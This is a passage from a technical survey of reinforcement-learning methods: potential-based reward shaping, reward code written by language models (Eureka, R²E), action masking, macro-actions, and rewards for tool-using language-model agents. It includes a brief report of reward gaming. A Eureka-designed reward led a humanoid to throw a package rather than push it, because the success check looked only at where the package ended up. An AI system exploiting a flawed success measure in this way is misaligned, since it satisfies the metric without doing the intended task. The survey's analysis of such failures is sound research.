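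A constraint model describes a task through variables and the rules that connect them, without listing its stages. *Shaping Reward Signals in Reinforcement Learning Using Constraint Programming* (Yin, Cappart and Pesant, 2025) derives a potential from such a model and estimated probabilities for its variables' values. On a planning task, this shortened training significantly, and the agent performed well on larger instances than it had trained on. The results depended little on how the model was formulated, but someone still has to write down the environment's rules correctly.

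### Optimising the reward itself

Instead of deriving a reward from a description, an algorithm can search for one that produces a good agent. This is a two-level optimisation problem:

inner level: π_r = the policy with the highest return under reward r

outer level: choose r to maximise J(π_r)

J measures how well the trained policy performs the actual task. Solving the problem as stated requires a full training run for every candidate reward. Existing methods avoid this by using knowledge of the solution or by improving the reward and the policy together.

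*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) starts with a teacher who already knows the best policy and its values. The EXPRD method searches for a reward that keeps the best policy optimal, speeds up learning and is zero in most places, so that people can understand it. These aims conflict. In the five-cell corridor, a single reward at the goal is easy to understand but gives no early guidance, while a full potential guides every step but changes the reward everywhere. EXPRD suits a teacher who can influence the learner only through rewards.

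Devidze's second method, EXPADARD, also takes the learner's current policy into account. If a learner already fetches a key reliably, rewarding it again for that helps little, so the teacher can move the reward to the next stage. Devidze tested both methods in a small grid of rooms and on a line where the agent must pick up a key before going to the goal. The EXPADARD tests included groups of learners with different starting policies.

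In EXPLORS, the agent learns its own extra reward during training, without a teacher, and combines it with an exploration bonus. The bonus matters because an agent that has never succeeded has no evidence about which extra rewards lead to success. Devidze tested EXPLORS with REINFORCE and Q-learning, including in environments with added distractor states.

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, give the job of designing the reward to a second reinforcement-learning agent, the Shaper. An earlier two-level method, published by Hu and colleagues in 2020, could adjust only the strength of a shaping reward that the designer had already supplied. The Shaper builds one from scratch while the first agent, the Controller, learns the task. If the Shaper chooses the number c_t at step t, the Controller receives

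F = c_t − c_{t−1}/γ

The second term takes back each payment on the next step, as generalized reward matching does with a delay of one step.

The Shaper's reward is the Controller's reward plus a bonus when the Controller reaches rarely visited states, minus a fixed penalty each time the Shaper switches shaping on. The penalty encourages the Shaper to concentrate shaping on the states where it helps most. Because both agents learn at once, the Controller's reward keeps changing, which can prevent learning from converging. Mguni and colleagues prove that their method converges and report better results than earlier shaping methods on difficult tasks with sparse rewards.

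### Reward code written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as program code. Eureka, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023, gives the model the simulator's source code and a description of the task. The model writes a batch of candidate reward functions, 16 per round according to *RF-Agent* (2026), and Eureka trains an agent on each. It keeps the candidate whose agent does best on the task and gives the model statistics on each component of that reward to use in writing the next batch. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

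The generated code usually replaces the training reward instead of adding a term F to it, so policy invariance is not guaranteed. As a safeguard, the system chooses between candidate rewards by their performance on the real task, but this is only as reliable as the measure of performance. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies this as a serious limitation, since Eureka can refine a reward but cannot define good performance itself.

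In the package task, Eureka produced a reward that trained the humanoid to throw the package to the target instead of pushing it. The success measure checked only where the package ended up, so throwing counted as success, and the statistics the model used to revise the reward showed no problem.

Lee and colleagues address this with a model that takes video as input. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, scores several recordings of each trained agent on every subtask, explains what went wrong, and rewrites the reward. They tested the method on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, with three runs per task. On the humanoid tasks, agents trained this way succeeded about as often as Eureka's but followed the instructions more closely. GPT-4.1, another model that takes video as input, did the final scoring, so the test favours a method that already uses this kind of feedback.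 Only their method solved the hardest tabletop task, plugging in a charger, and the simulator measured that success directly.

Training so many agents takes a lot of computation. In the tabletop experiments, five rounds with four candidates each require 20 trained agents per task, or a billion simulated steps at 50 million steps per agent. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) cites this computational load as the reason for a different approach, in which the language model rewrites the robot's control code after each attempt. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two successors to Eureka from 2025 that need less computation. CARD refines reward code by examining the agent's behaviour, without a new training run in every round, and PROF works from previously recorded data.

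Eureka can also lose a good reward, because each round builds only on the best candidate from the previous round, even if that whole batch was worse than an earlier one. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and prompts the model in three roles: proposing unusual new rewards, making cautious repairs to the current best, and combining two good ones. Over the rounds, the system shifts from new ideas to repairs and combinations. RF-Agent, an earlier system from 2026, organises its candidates as a search tree instead.

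Chang and colleagues compared the systems on six simulated robot tasks, using the same language model for each. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the result with a sparse reward and 1 the result with the expert-written reward:

| Reward | Average of six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Most of the apparent advantage comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The expert-written reward scored 0.123 on this task and R²E scored 1, which becomes 8.1 on the scaled measure. Without this task, the systems rank in the same order, but the improvements are much smaller. R²E also had the highest average success rate on eight more tasks, all of which need two hands.

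### Robot manipulation in 2026

Many recent robot systems start from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers first train it to imitate human demonstrations and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, and Su, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *IG-RFT*, both add rewards for progress through subtasks during this second stage. GORDON trains new policies from scratch with rewards learned from videos. The success rates, in per cent, are:

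| System and test | Imitation only | Comparison method | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomicRL, ten simulated tasks | 89.0 | 95.4 (PPO) | 99.0 |
| AtomicRL, five simulated tasks in a row | 45.3 | 70.6 (PPO) | 80.1 |
| AtomicRL, three tasks on a real robot | 48.0 | 61.3 (PPO) | 69.3 |
| IG-RFT, four tasks on a real robot | 18.8 | 40.0 (learning from recordings) | 85.0 |
| GORDON, four simulated tasks | – | 49.0 (hand-written rewards for each stage) | 74.4 |

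Each full system differs from its comparison method in more than the reward, so the gaps overstate the contribution of shaping.

AtomicRL divides a task into K subtasks and trains a small network on labelled demonstrations to recognise which subtask the robot is on and how far it has got. If the robot is on subtask z and at progress level c out of B, its potential is

Φ = (z − 1 + c/B)/K

With four subtasks of five progress levels each, a robot at level 2 of the third subtask has a potential of (2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues add the usual shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), multiplied by a coefficient that falls linearly during training. They give no shaping reward on the last step of an episode, which can change the best policy, as in the corridor with two exits. With γ close to 1, a robot that fails at a potential of 0.6 keeps a total shaping reward of almost 0.6 times the coefficient.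 This flaw disappears if the coefficient falls to zero.

The test of each component started from a weaker model and used the ten simulated tasks. PPO alone reached 78.2% success, and adding the progress reward without fading raised this to 81.8%. A change to credit assignment raised success to 87.8% without any shaping. If the robot completes two subtasks and fails the third, this change reduces the blame assigned to its actions in the first two. Adding the progress reward to this version gave 89.0% without fading and 89.6% with it. With 50 trials per task, or 500 in total, the 3.6-point gain under PPO is only 18 extra successes, and the gain from fading is three, which could easily be chance.

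IG-RFT bases its subtask reward on when each subtask ends in a recorded episode, as labeled by a language model. The potential rises from 0 to 1 in smooth steps, one around each of these times, and harder subtasks can have larger steps. The reward at each time step is the increase in potential, and a successful episode also earns a small constant reward per time step. The method doesn't need to measure distance, so it works for very different tasks. However, the potential depends on the episode's final length, so it isn't a function of the current state, and the standard invariance theorem doesn't cover it directly.

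Much of IG-RFT's 85.0% success rate comes from human help. During the last stage of training, an operator took over when the robot was about to fail, and the system learned from the corrections. Before this stage, it succeeded in 40.0% of trials, no better than the comparison method. A test that removed only the subtask reward is more informative about that reward's effect. On the two hardest tasks, packing a parcel and putting drinks on a shelf, successes fell from 31 of 40 trials to 20, and the average share of subtasks completed fell from 92% to 61%. Removing the constant reward instead reduced successes by four.

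GORDON learns its reward from 25 demonstration videos per robot-arm task, without a record of the robot's actions. It represents each frame as a graph of objects and the distances between them, leaving out the robot, whose movements would otherwise dominate. A network learns to give similar codes to scenes at the same stage of the task. The reward is the negative distance between the current scene's code and the average code of the finished scenes, plus a bonus of 5 when a classifier classifies the task as complete.

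This reward jumps when the robot opens a box or puts an object in place, and GORDON uses the jumps to divide the task into stages. It then learns a separate reward and policy for each stage. Across four tasks, its success rate ranged from 56.2% for taking shoes out of a box to 95.0% for putting an item in a drawer. Two earlier methods that learned one reward for the whole task from the same kind of videos never completed any of the four. RoboHorizon, which uses a language model to write rewards for each stage, averaged 39.1%, but that figure comes from RoboHorizon's own paper, which used a different simulator. GORDON's training relied on exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

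Protopapa and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on the shoe-box task. With only a bonus for completing each stage, the agents learned to open the box and often to place the first shoe, but never the second. With only the learned distance, they opened the box but almost never placed a shoe. Using both, with the simulator triggering the bonus, raised success on the full task from 0 to 58.0%, though results varied widely between the five runs. With GORDON's own classifier triggering the bonus instead, success reached 81.5% and varied much less.

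## Removing actions from the agent's choices

A shaping reward guides an agent but still lets it try every action. Random search opens the ten-position lock in 1,398,100 steps on average. If the designer removes two of the three wrong actions at every position, the average for n positions becomes E(n) = 2(E(n − 1) + 1). For ten positions, this is 2(2¹⁰ − 1) = 2,046 steps, about 1/683 of the original number.

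An agent that remembers its mistakes gains far less from removing actions. Its maximum number of steps falls from 175 with four actions to 65 with two. The designer also has to know something about the lock, because removing two actions at random from each position leaves the right combination available with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

### When a restriction is harmless

A restriction leaves the best return from the starting state unchanged if and only if some optimal policy uses only allowed actions in the states it visits. To preserve the best return from every state, the designer must leave at least one action with the highest Q-value in each state.

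Removing two actions can hurt the agent's performance even if removing either one alone would not. If the goal is above and to the right of the starting cell in a grid, going up first and going right first are equally good. The designer can safely remove either move from the starting cell, but removing both rules out every shortest path to the goal.

Removing the best action can greatly reduce the agent's return even when a nearly equal action remains. If every state keeps an action whose Q-value is within ε of the highest, the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), and the five-cell corridor reaches this limit. Removing "right" in cell 0 leaves "left", whose Q-value is only 0.043 lower. But that Q-value is calculated as if the agent could go right on the next step. Without "right", the agent never leaves the cell and loses the full 0.857, 20 times the difference in Q-values.

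### How a mask changes the policy and its gradient

The network of a policy-gradient agent gives each action a score. The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^score for each action by the sum over all actions. Huang and Ontañón, in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show what a mask does to this calculation in a task with four actions, where the episode ends after one action and always pays 1. All four scores start at 1. The agent chooses a₀, and the mask forbids a₂:

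| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score with mask | 1 | 1 | −10⁸ | 1 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The gradient for the chosen action is 1 minus its probability, and the gradient for any other action is the negative of that action's probability. The mask replaces the score of a₂ with a large negative number, so its probability and gradient both become zero.

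Training the masked policy still uses a correct policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any given state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters. The standard policy gradient theorem therefore applies to the masked policy, which is the one that chooses the actions.

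Because the gradient is zero, the network also learns nothing directly about a forbidden action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the score of an allowed action that turns out badly, but not the score of a forbidden one. If the mask is later removed, the forbidden action may look like the better choice.

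A Q-learning agent must use the mask to exclude disallowed actions both when it chooses an action and when it finds the largest Q(s′, a′) for its update. Without the mask in the update, it learns from the values of actions it can never take.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Game-playing systems such as OpenAI Five already used action masks when Huang and Ontañón ran the first careful comparison of masks and penalties in 2020. Their agent played a small real-time strategy game, earning a reward of 1 when a worker harvested a resource and another 1 when the worker brought it back to base. Each action consists of eight separate choices, including which map cell holds the unit to command. Usually only two cells are valid, so a random choice of cell is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

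The mask covered this choice and the choice of a unit to attack. Other agents had no mask and received one of the four penalties for invalid actions, from 0 to −1. Huang and Ontañón trained all agents with PPO for 500,000 steps and averaged the returns over four runs:

| Map | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training | Gradient ignores the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
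| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 40.0 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. The penalised agents found a first reward within 3.5% of the training time on every map, but on the larger maps they failed to improve from there. With a penalty of −1 on the 10×10 map, the agents learned to avoid invalid units but harvested nothing. Agents trained without a penalty on the 24×24 map chose an invalid unit in almost 198 of the 200 steps of an episode.

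When the mask was removed after training, agents that had trained with it still did better than the penalised agents on the larger maps. But on the 24×24 map, about 150 of the 200 actions they took per episode selected an invalid unit.

The last column comes from a programming shortcut in which the agent samples from the masked probabilities but updates with the unmasked gradient. In the four-action example, this update would also lower the score of a₂, which the agent could not have chosen. The shortcut gave the highest return on the smallest map, where the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But on the largest map, agents trained this way took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for those trained with the correct gradient. Their policies also changed much more from one update to the next, which could cause problems in harder tasks.

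### What agents miss with and without a mask

Penalties can fail even when the agent quickly learns which actions are invalid, because a neural network may also lower an action's score in states where it is valid. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe a corridor that leads to a staircase, where "descend" works only on the stairs. Each failed attempt in the corridor lowers the score of "descend" there. The network uses many of the same features to represent the staircase, so the score also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever seen it.

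For scores that are linear in fixed features, they proved that the probability of choosing "descend" on first reaching the stairs is at most

e^(−K)/n

Here n is the number of actions, and K is the sum of how much of each earlier decrease carried over to the staircase. The deep networks tested behaved the same way. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames.

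A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The bonus guarantees each action a minimum probability, but that minimum can be too low to be useful. It is e^(−10,000) when the largest reward is 1, γ = 0.99 and the bonus weight is 0.01.

A mask prevents this suppression, but the network then has no reason to learn what a staircase looks like. To give it one, Zabounidis and colleagues added outputs that predict which actions are valid and trained them on the true mask. They gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour. The table shows the returns of their strongest network in Craftax:

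| Training | Tested with the true mask | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and predicted validity | 48.8 | 43.2, using the predicted mask |

The agent trained with only the mask became useless without it. Performance fell less in the strategy game, possibly because the mask there covered only two of the eight choices, so the agents still had some experience of invalid commands.

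When no mask will be available later, the predictor raises the masked agent's final return in Craftax to about that of an agent trained without a mask from the beginning, but not above it. The main difference between the two agents is that the unmasked one spends much of its training recovering from suppression.

The predictor was right 99% of the time, but even small error rates can compound over a long task. Suppose a mask has a 99% chance of keeping the one action the agent needs at each step, and its errors are independent. It would keep all ten correct actions of the lock 90% of the time, but all the actions needed for a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 times. Wrongly allowing a useless action only wastes time, so a learned mask should remove an action only on strong evidence.

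### Learning which actions to remove

In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) built this caution into an agent for Zork, a text adventure in which players type commands. If a player tries to climb a tree where there is none, the game replies that there are no trees to climb. The agent receives this feedback as an elimination signal that is 1 if the action was invalid and 0 otherwise.

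The agent learns much faster from this signal than from the reward. An invalid action that changes nothing delays the agent by only one step, so with γ = 0.99 its Q-value is 1% below that of the best action. Zahavy and colleagues calculate that detecting this difference from noisy returns takes on the order of (1 − γ)⁻⁵ = 10¹⁰ samples for each invalid action in each state.

For each action, a linear model predicts the elimination signal from features of the state. The agent removes an action when

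predicted signal − margin of error > ℓ

where ℓ is the highest average signal that a valid action can have. The margin shrinks as the agent tries the action in similar states. In the simplest case, every state has the same single feature, and the model starts with the weight of one imaginary observation of 0. After n rejections in a row, it predicts n/(n + 1). With the settings from the Zork experiments, the margin is √(0.5/(n + 1)) and ℓ is 0.6, so the agent removes the action after the seventh rejection, when 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625.

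Zahavy and colleagues assume that only strictly suboptimal actions are invalid, so removing an invalid action does no harm. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test never removes a valid action, and Q-learning converges to the optimal values of all valid actions if the agent keeps trying every action that remains. The agent tries an invalid action at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times in a state, where β sets the width of the margin and u is the lowest average signal of an invalid action.

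The proof assumes that the features are fixed and that the average signal is linear in them. The Zork agent took its features from a neural network that was still learning, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

In one Zork quest with 215 actions, elimination clearly beat ordinary deep Q-learning and did about as well as an agent with 35 hand-picked actions. In the full game, which has a maximum score of 350, the agent scored 16 with 1,227 actions and 39 with a set of 131. Both scores were higher than those of earlier agents with action sets of roughly similar size. The smaller set came from a tutorial for solving the game, so it contained a good deal of information about the solution, and elimination didn't make up for the lack of that information in the larger set.

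A less strict approach keeps every action but lowers the values of rejected ones. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) adds a term to deep Q-learning that pushes the value of a rejected action at least 0.1 below the values of actions that a classifier predicts are valid. If the classifier is wrong, the agent can still try the action and correct the error. The paper's test maze had 15 actions, three of which worked in each room. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit in 20% of episodes, while the modified version learned a near-optimal policy.

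Not every environment reports invalid actions. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, measure instead how much an action changes what happens next:

C(a) = average of log [P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)]

The average is over the next states s′ that follow a, and the denominator is the probability of s′ when the agent follows its usual policy. Predicting the next state is hard when states are images, so the method uses an equivalent formula based on a model that predicts which action led from s to s′.

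The measure shows how much an action differs from the agent's average behaviour, not whether the action does anything. Suppose an agent picks at random among four actions, one that moves it and three that do nothing. The move scores log 4 ≈ 1.39, and the others each score log(4/3) ≈ 0.29. If instead three actions lead to three different places and one does nothing, all four score 1.39.

Liu and colleagues found that few actions have no effect, so they group actions with similar results and then compare the effects within each group. They keep an action if its share of the group's total effect is above a threshold. If a group consists of three exact duplicates, each has a share of one third, so a higher threshold would remove all three, even if the agent needed that move. The method also does not use the task reward, so it does not guarantee that the remaining actions allow an optimal policy.

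Over five runs per test, an agent using this method learned faster than agents using PPO or an earlier grouping method in mazes with 64 and 128 actions, in most of the eight grid-world tasks and in three Atari games. In one grid world, where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box, it finished the task by step 100,000, when the other agents were still exploring the first room. These comparisons don't count the experience the method needs beforehand to train its models.

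### When checking an action is expensive

Sometimes a designer has an exact test for valid actions, but running it on every action would take too long. In civil engineering, for example, checking one design change may require a long simulation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies an agent that checks only the actions it tries. An invalid action ends the episode. The researchers object to using penalties in this setting because a penalty mixes a fixed fact, whether the action is valid, with noisy rewards, so the agent may repeat a violation it has already seen.

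In this model, each action has a validity score that is linear in d known features, and trying the action reveals its exact score. Each mistake by a sensible agent therefore determines at least one of the d unknown weights, so the agent makes at most d mistakes, however many actions there are. If the reward per step is at most 1 and an episode has H steps, the agent loses at most d × H reward in total. In the worst case, any algorithm loses at least about a quarter of that.

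An agent can also lose less reward by choosing where to make its mistakes. For example, a room might have many doors, one of which leads to a total reward of 100. Some others lead to a long hallway that gives a reward of 98 along the way and ends at a copy of the doors, where the right choice adds 1. Testing a door in the first room can lose the whole episode's reward, while testing its copy loses at most 1. An optimistic agent never uses the hallway, because any untested door might lead to 100. Reboul and colleagues' alternative assigns a value to information and looks for the place where getting it loses the least reward. In 1,000 small random tasks, the two methods did about equally well from scratch, but the alternative lost less reward when it started with a similar mask from an earlier task.

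### Masks for continuous actions

A robot's action is often a set of numbers, such as the force on each motor, so a designer cannot list the forbidden ones. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, describe the allowed actions in each state as a convex shape inside the full range and offer three ways to keep the agent inside it:

- The ray mask shrinks the full range onto the allowed shape along straight lines from the shape's centre. If the full range is −1 to 1 and the allowed range is 0 to 0.5, an action of 1 becomes 0.5 and an action of 0.5 becomes 0.33.
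- The generator mask builds the shape from a centre and a fixed number of directions. The agent chooses how far to go in each direction, from −1 to 1, and any choice gives an allowed action.
- The distributional mask cuts off the agent's probability distribution outside the shape, much like a mask for discrete actions.

With the ray mask, the policy gradient keeps its usual form because the shrinking doesn't depend on the network's parameters. The distributional mask adds a term to the gradient for the probability it cuts off. Stolz and colleagues ignore this term because it is too hard to compute.

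They compared the masks with ordinary PPO and with a simpler rule that replaces each forbidden action with a random allowed one. The table gives average returns over ten runs. The quadrotor is a drone with four motors that has to hold its position:

| | Reaching a goal past an obstacle | Quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −71.0 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.68 | 235 |
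| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.66 | – |

On the quadrotor, random replacement did about as well as the masks, so removing bad actions mattered more there than the method of removing them. The walking robot had a limit on its total power, and any action above the limit ended the episode. More than 92% of the full action range exceeded the limit, so ordinary PPO barely began to learn. The ray mask helped the agent work within the limit. When Stolz and colleagues stopped enforcing the limit, ordinary PPO did slightly better than the ray mask, but almost all its actions exceeded the limit.

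Masks also take time to compute. In the walking task, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so it was left out. Finding the allowed shape can be even harder. A single convex shape also cannot describe two separate safe options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

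### Choosing the actions by hand

Before training starts, many designers remove controls that seem unnecessary. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that all the top entrants in several video-game competitions had changed the action set. Entrants in a Minecraft contest often removed "sneak" and "backward", and some kept "attack" always on.

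Kanervisto and colleagues tested changes to the action set in several games. In a StarCraft II exercise about training soldiers, masking unavailable actions was crucial for learning, and keeping only the necessary actions improved the final score further. There was no benefit in two simpler exercises. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly, probably because random backward steps undo forward ones.

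In the shooter Doom, agents with more controls did better in the two harder scenarios, collecting medical kits in a maze and fighting enemies. This was true even though an agent can reach any point with only "forward" and "turn left". An agent that can still finish a task after losing some actions may therefore do it less well than before.

In the Atari racing game Enduro, agents with all 18 joystick actions outperformed agents with only the nine that the game uses, although the other nine duplicate them. Both action sets allow an optimal policy, so removing the duplicates meets the harmlessness condition. But the duplicates change how often an agent makes each move when it acts at random, which may have helped exploration.

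Kanervisto and colleagues advise starting with only the necessary actions, turning continuous controls into a few discrete choices, and adding actions back once the agent learns. Berner and colleagues' warning about giving OpenAI Five new actions applies to adding actions back.

### Macro-actions

A macro-action is a sequence of actions, or a small policy, that the agent selects with a single decision. In the lock, suppose the designer supplies eight macro-actions of five moves each. One opens the first half, another opens the second, and any macro-action stops if a wrong move sends the agent back to the start. Random search now needs two correct decisions in a row from eight options, which on average takes 8 + 8² = 72 decisions, or at most 360 moves. If the list lacks the right sequence for either half, the agent can never open the lock.

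A macro-action can also respond to what happens while it runs. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013) divides the states into regions and makes each macro-action a local policy, such as leaving a room by a particular door. The agent makes a new decision only at the border of a region, so the planner needs only the border states. This smaller model is quicker to solve, but it only approximates the original because it leaves out every policy that switches macro-actions partway through a region.

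Recent robot-learning methods let the agent compose the sequence itself. In Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, the agent chooses a fixed number h of actions at once, called a chunk, and learns a Q-value for the whole chunk:

Q(s, chunk) ← r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹ r_{h−1} + γʰ × (value of the next chunk)

Each update carries a reward back h steps instead of one. In the corridor of 1,000 moves, Q-learning needs 1,000 walks before its first move gains any value, and chunks of five moves would cut that to 200. Ordinary multi-step methods are biased because they credit a single action with rewards that depended on later actions from an older policy. The chunk update avoids this bias because a chunk's value already refers to all of its actions.

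Chunks give the agent more options at each decision. With four actions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible chunks of five, so Li and colleagues use recorded demonstrations to show the agent which sequences make sense. On five groups of long simulated tasks with sparse rewards, most of them involving robot arms, their agent needed less practice to learn than earlier methods that also started from demonstrations.

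An agent that commits to a chunk of actions cannot react until the chunk ends. This does no harm if every action has a predictable effect, because the agent can plan the whole sequence in advance. But if an object slips halfway through a chunk, a robot finishes the old plan before it responds. *SEAR* (2026) reports that simply adding chunks to a standard algorithm gives poor results. Its agent plans again before finishing a chunk. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the chunk length instead. Its robot arm commits to 16 actions while moving through empty space and to a single action when handling an object.

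## Language-model agents: step rewards and limited tools

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it works as an agent, it writes a message that usually contains reasoning and a command for a tool, such as a web search or a program to run. The tool returns its output, and the model reads it and writes the next message. A message and the response to it make up one turn.

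An MDP can describe this process at two levels. At the token level, the state is the text so far, and each action adds one token. At the turn level, an action is a whole message, much like a robot's action chunk, and the next state depends on what the tool does. The full state also includes things the agent can't see, such as the database behind a website, so the agent has to rely on the conversation so far. A step reward for such an agent usually covers one turn.

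Typical agent runs last 10 to more than 100 turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment. The reward is usually a single 1 or 0 at the end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training of language models uses γ = 1. With that setting and a single final reward, every turn in a run has the same return, so the update, as with REINFORCE, doesn't separate the turn that ruined a run from the sound ones.

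A trainer could measure what one turn contributed by restoring the exact situation before it, substituting another action and finishing the run both ways. But many live websites and services can't be restored, and Zhang shows that transcripts can't always replace this test. Suppose a hidden condition is equally likely to be on or off. The agent uses the first of two tools when the condition is on and the second when it is off, and every run succeeds. These transcripts fit two possibilities. In one, the first tool always works and the second works only when the condition is off. In the other, the second tool always works and the first works only when the condition is on. The first tool is therefore better in one case and worse in the other, but the transcripts are the same in both.

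### Groups in which every attempt fails

Many of these agents learn by group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a policy-gradient method that needs no separate value estimate. The model attempts the same task G times, and each attempt gets the advantage

(its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

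An agent that succeeds with probability p fails all G attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEV* that for groups of eight attempts, this is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. A model with 27 billion parameters solved only 3.2% of their 1,170 training tasks in single attempts. At that rate, at least 46% of groups of 24 attempts would fail completely, and more would if the successes came from a few easy tasks. Trainers often discard such groups and sample others, which moves training away from the hardest tasks.

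### Four rewards for a travel plan

A designer can make failed attempts informative by grading them more finely. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of grading on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent uses six search tools to plan a trip. A program checks that the finished plan follows common sense, such as using only hotels that exist, and meets the user's constraints, such as the budget. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

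The four rewards were:

- Dense: the shares of checks passed, plus points for passing all checks of one kind.
- Semi-dense: one point for passing all the common-sense checks, one for meeting all the user's constraints and one more for doing both, so a plan scores 0, 1 or 3.
- Sparse: 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
- Dense to sparse: a change from the first of these rewards to the success reward during training.

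All four grade only the finished plan, so none of them shows which turns were good. The experiment therefore tests finer grading of outcomes, not step rewards.

Wu and colleagues used three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model first imitated 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model, averaging 9.2 tool calls, and then trained with GRPO on 1,000 travel requests. The tests were 1,000 new travel requests and seven sets of factual questions, which the agent answered with a single Wikipedia search tool. The results, in per cent, are:

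| Model and test | After imitation | Dense | Semi-dense | Sparse | Dense to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, travel | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3B, travel | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7B, travel | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |
| 1.5B, questions | 11.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| 3B, questions | 30.7 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| 7B, questions | 41.9 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 38.7 | 41.1 |

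Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need the staged reward, that the largest model does best with the dense one, and that rewarding success alone is not enough. Their results don't fully support the last conclusion. The sparse reward came within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best reward at the three model sizes. With 1,000 test requests, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs.

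The training algorithm and the difficulty of the training requests mattered more than the choice of reward. With the semi-dense reward, a variant of GRPO that branches off new attempts where the model is uncertain raised the 1.5B model's score from 30.1% to 37.5%, a larger gain than that model got from any change of reward. The variant lowered the 7B model's score. The 3B model reached only 25.9% when it trained on hard requests alone, compared with 49.9% for a mixture, even though the staged reward gave partial credit at first.

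After training with the dense reward, the 7B model scored 5.2 points lower on the factual questions than it had before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues argue that overly dense rewards tie the model to the travel task. But the score also fell by 3.2 points with the sparse reward, so density can't be the whole explanation. The ranking of the four rewards also changed with model size, with the staged reward worst for the 1.5B model and best for the 3B model.

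### A learned measure of progress on websites

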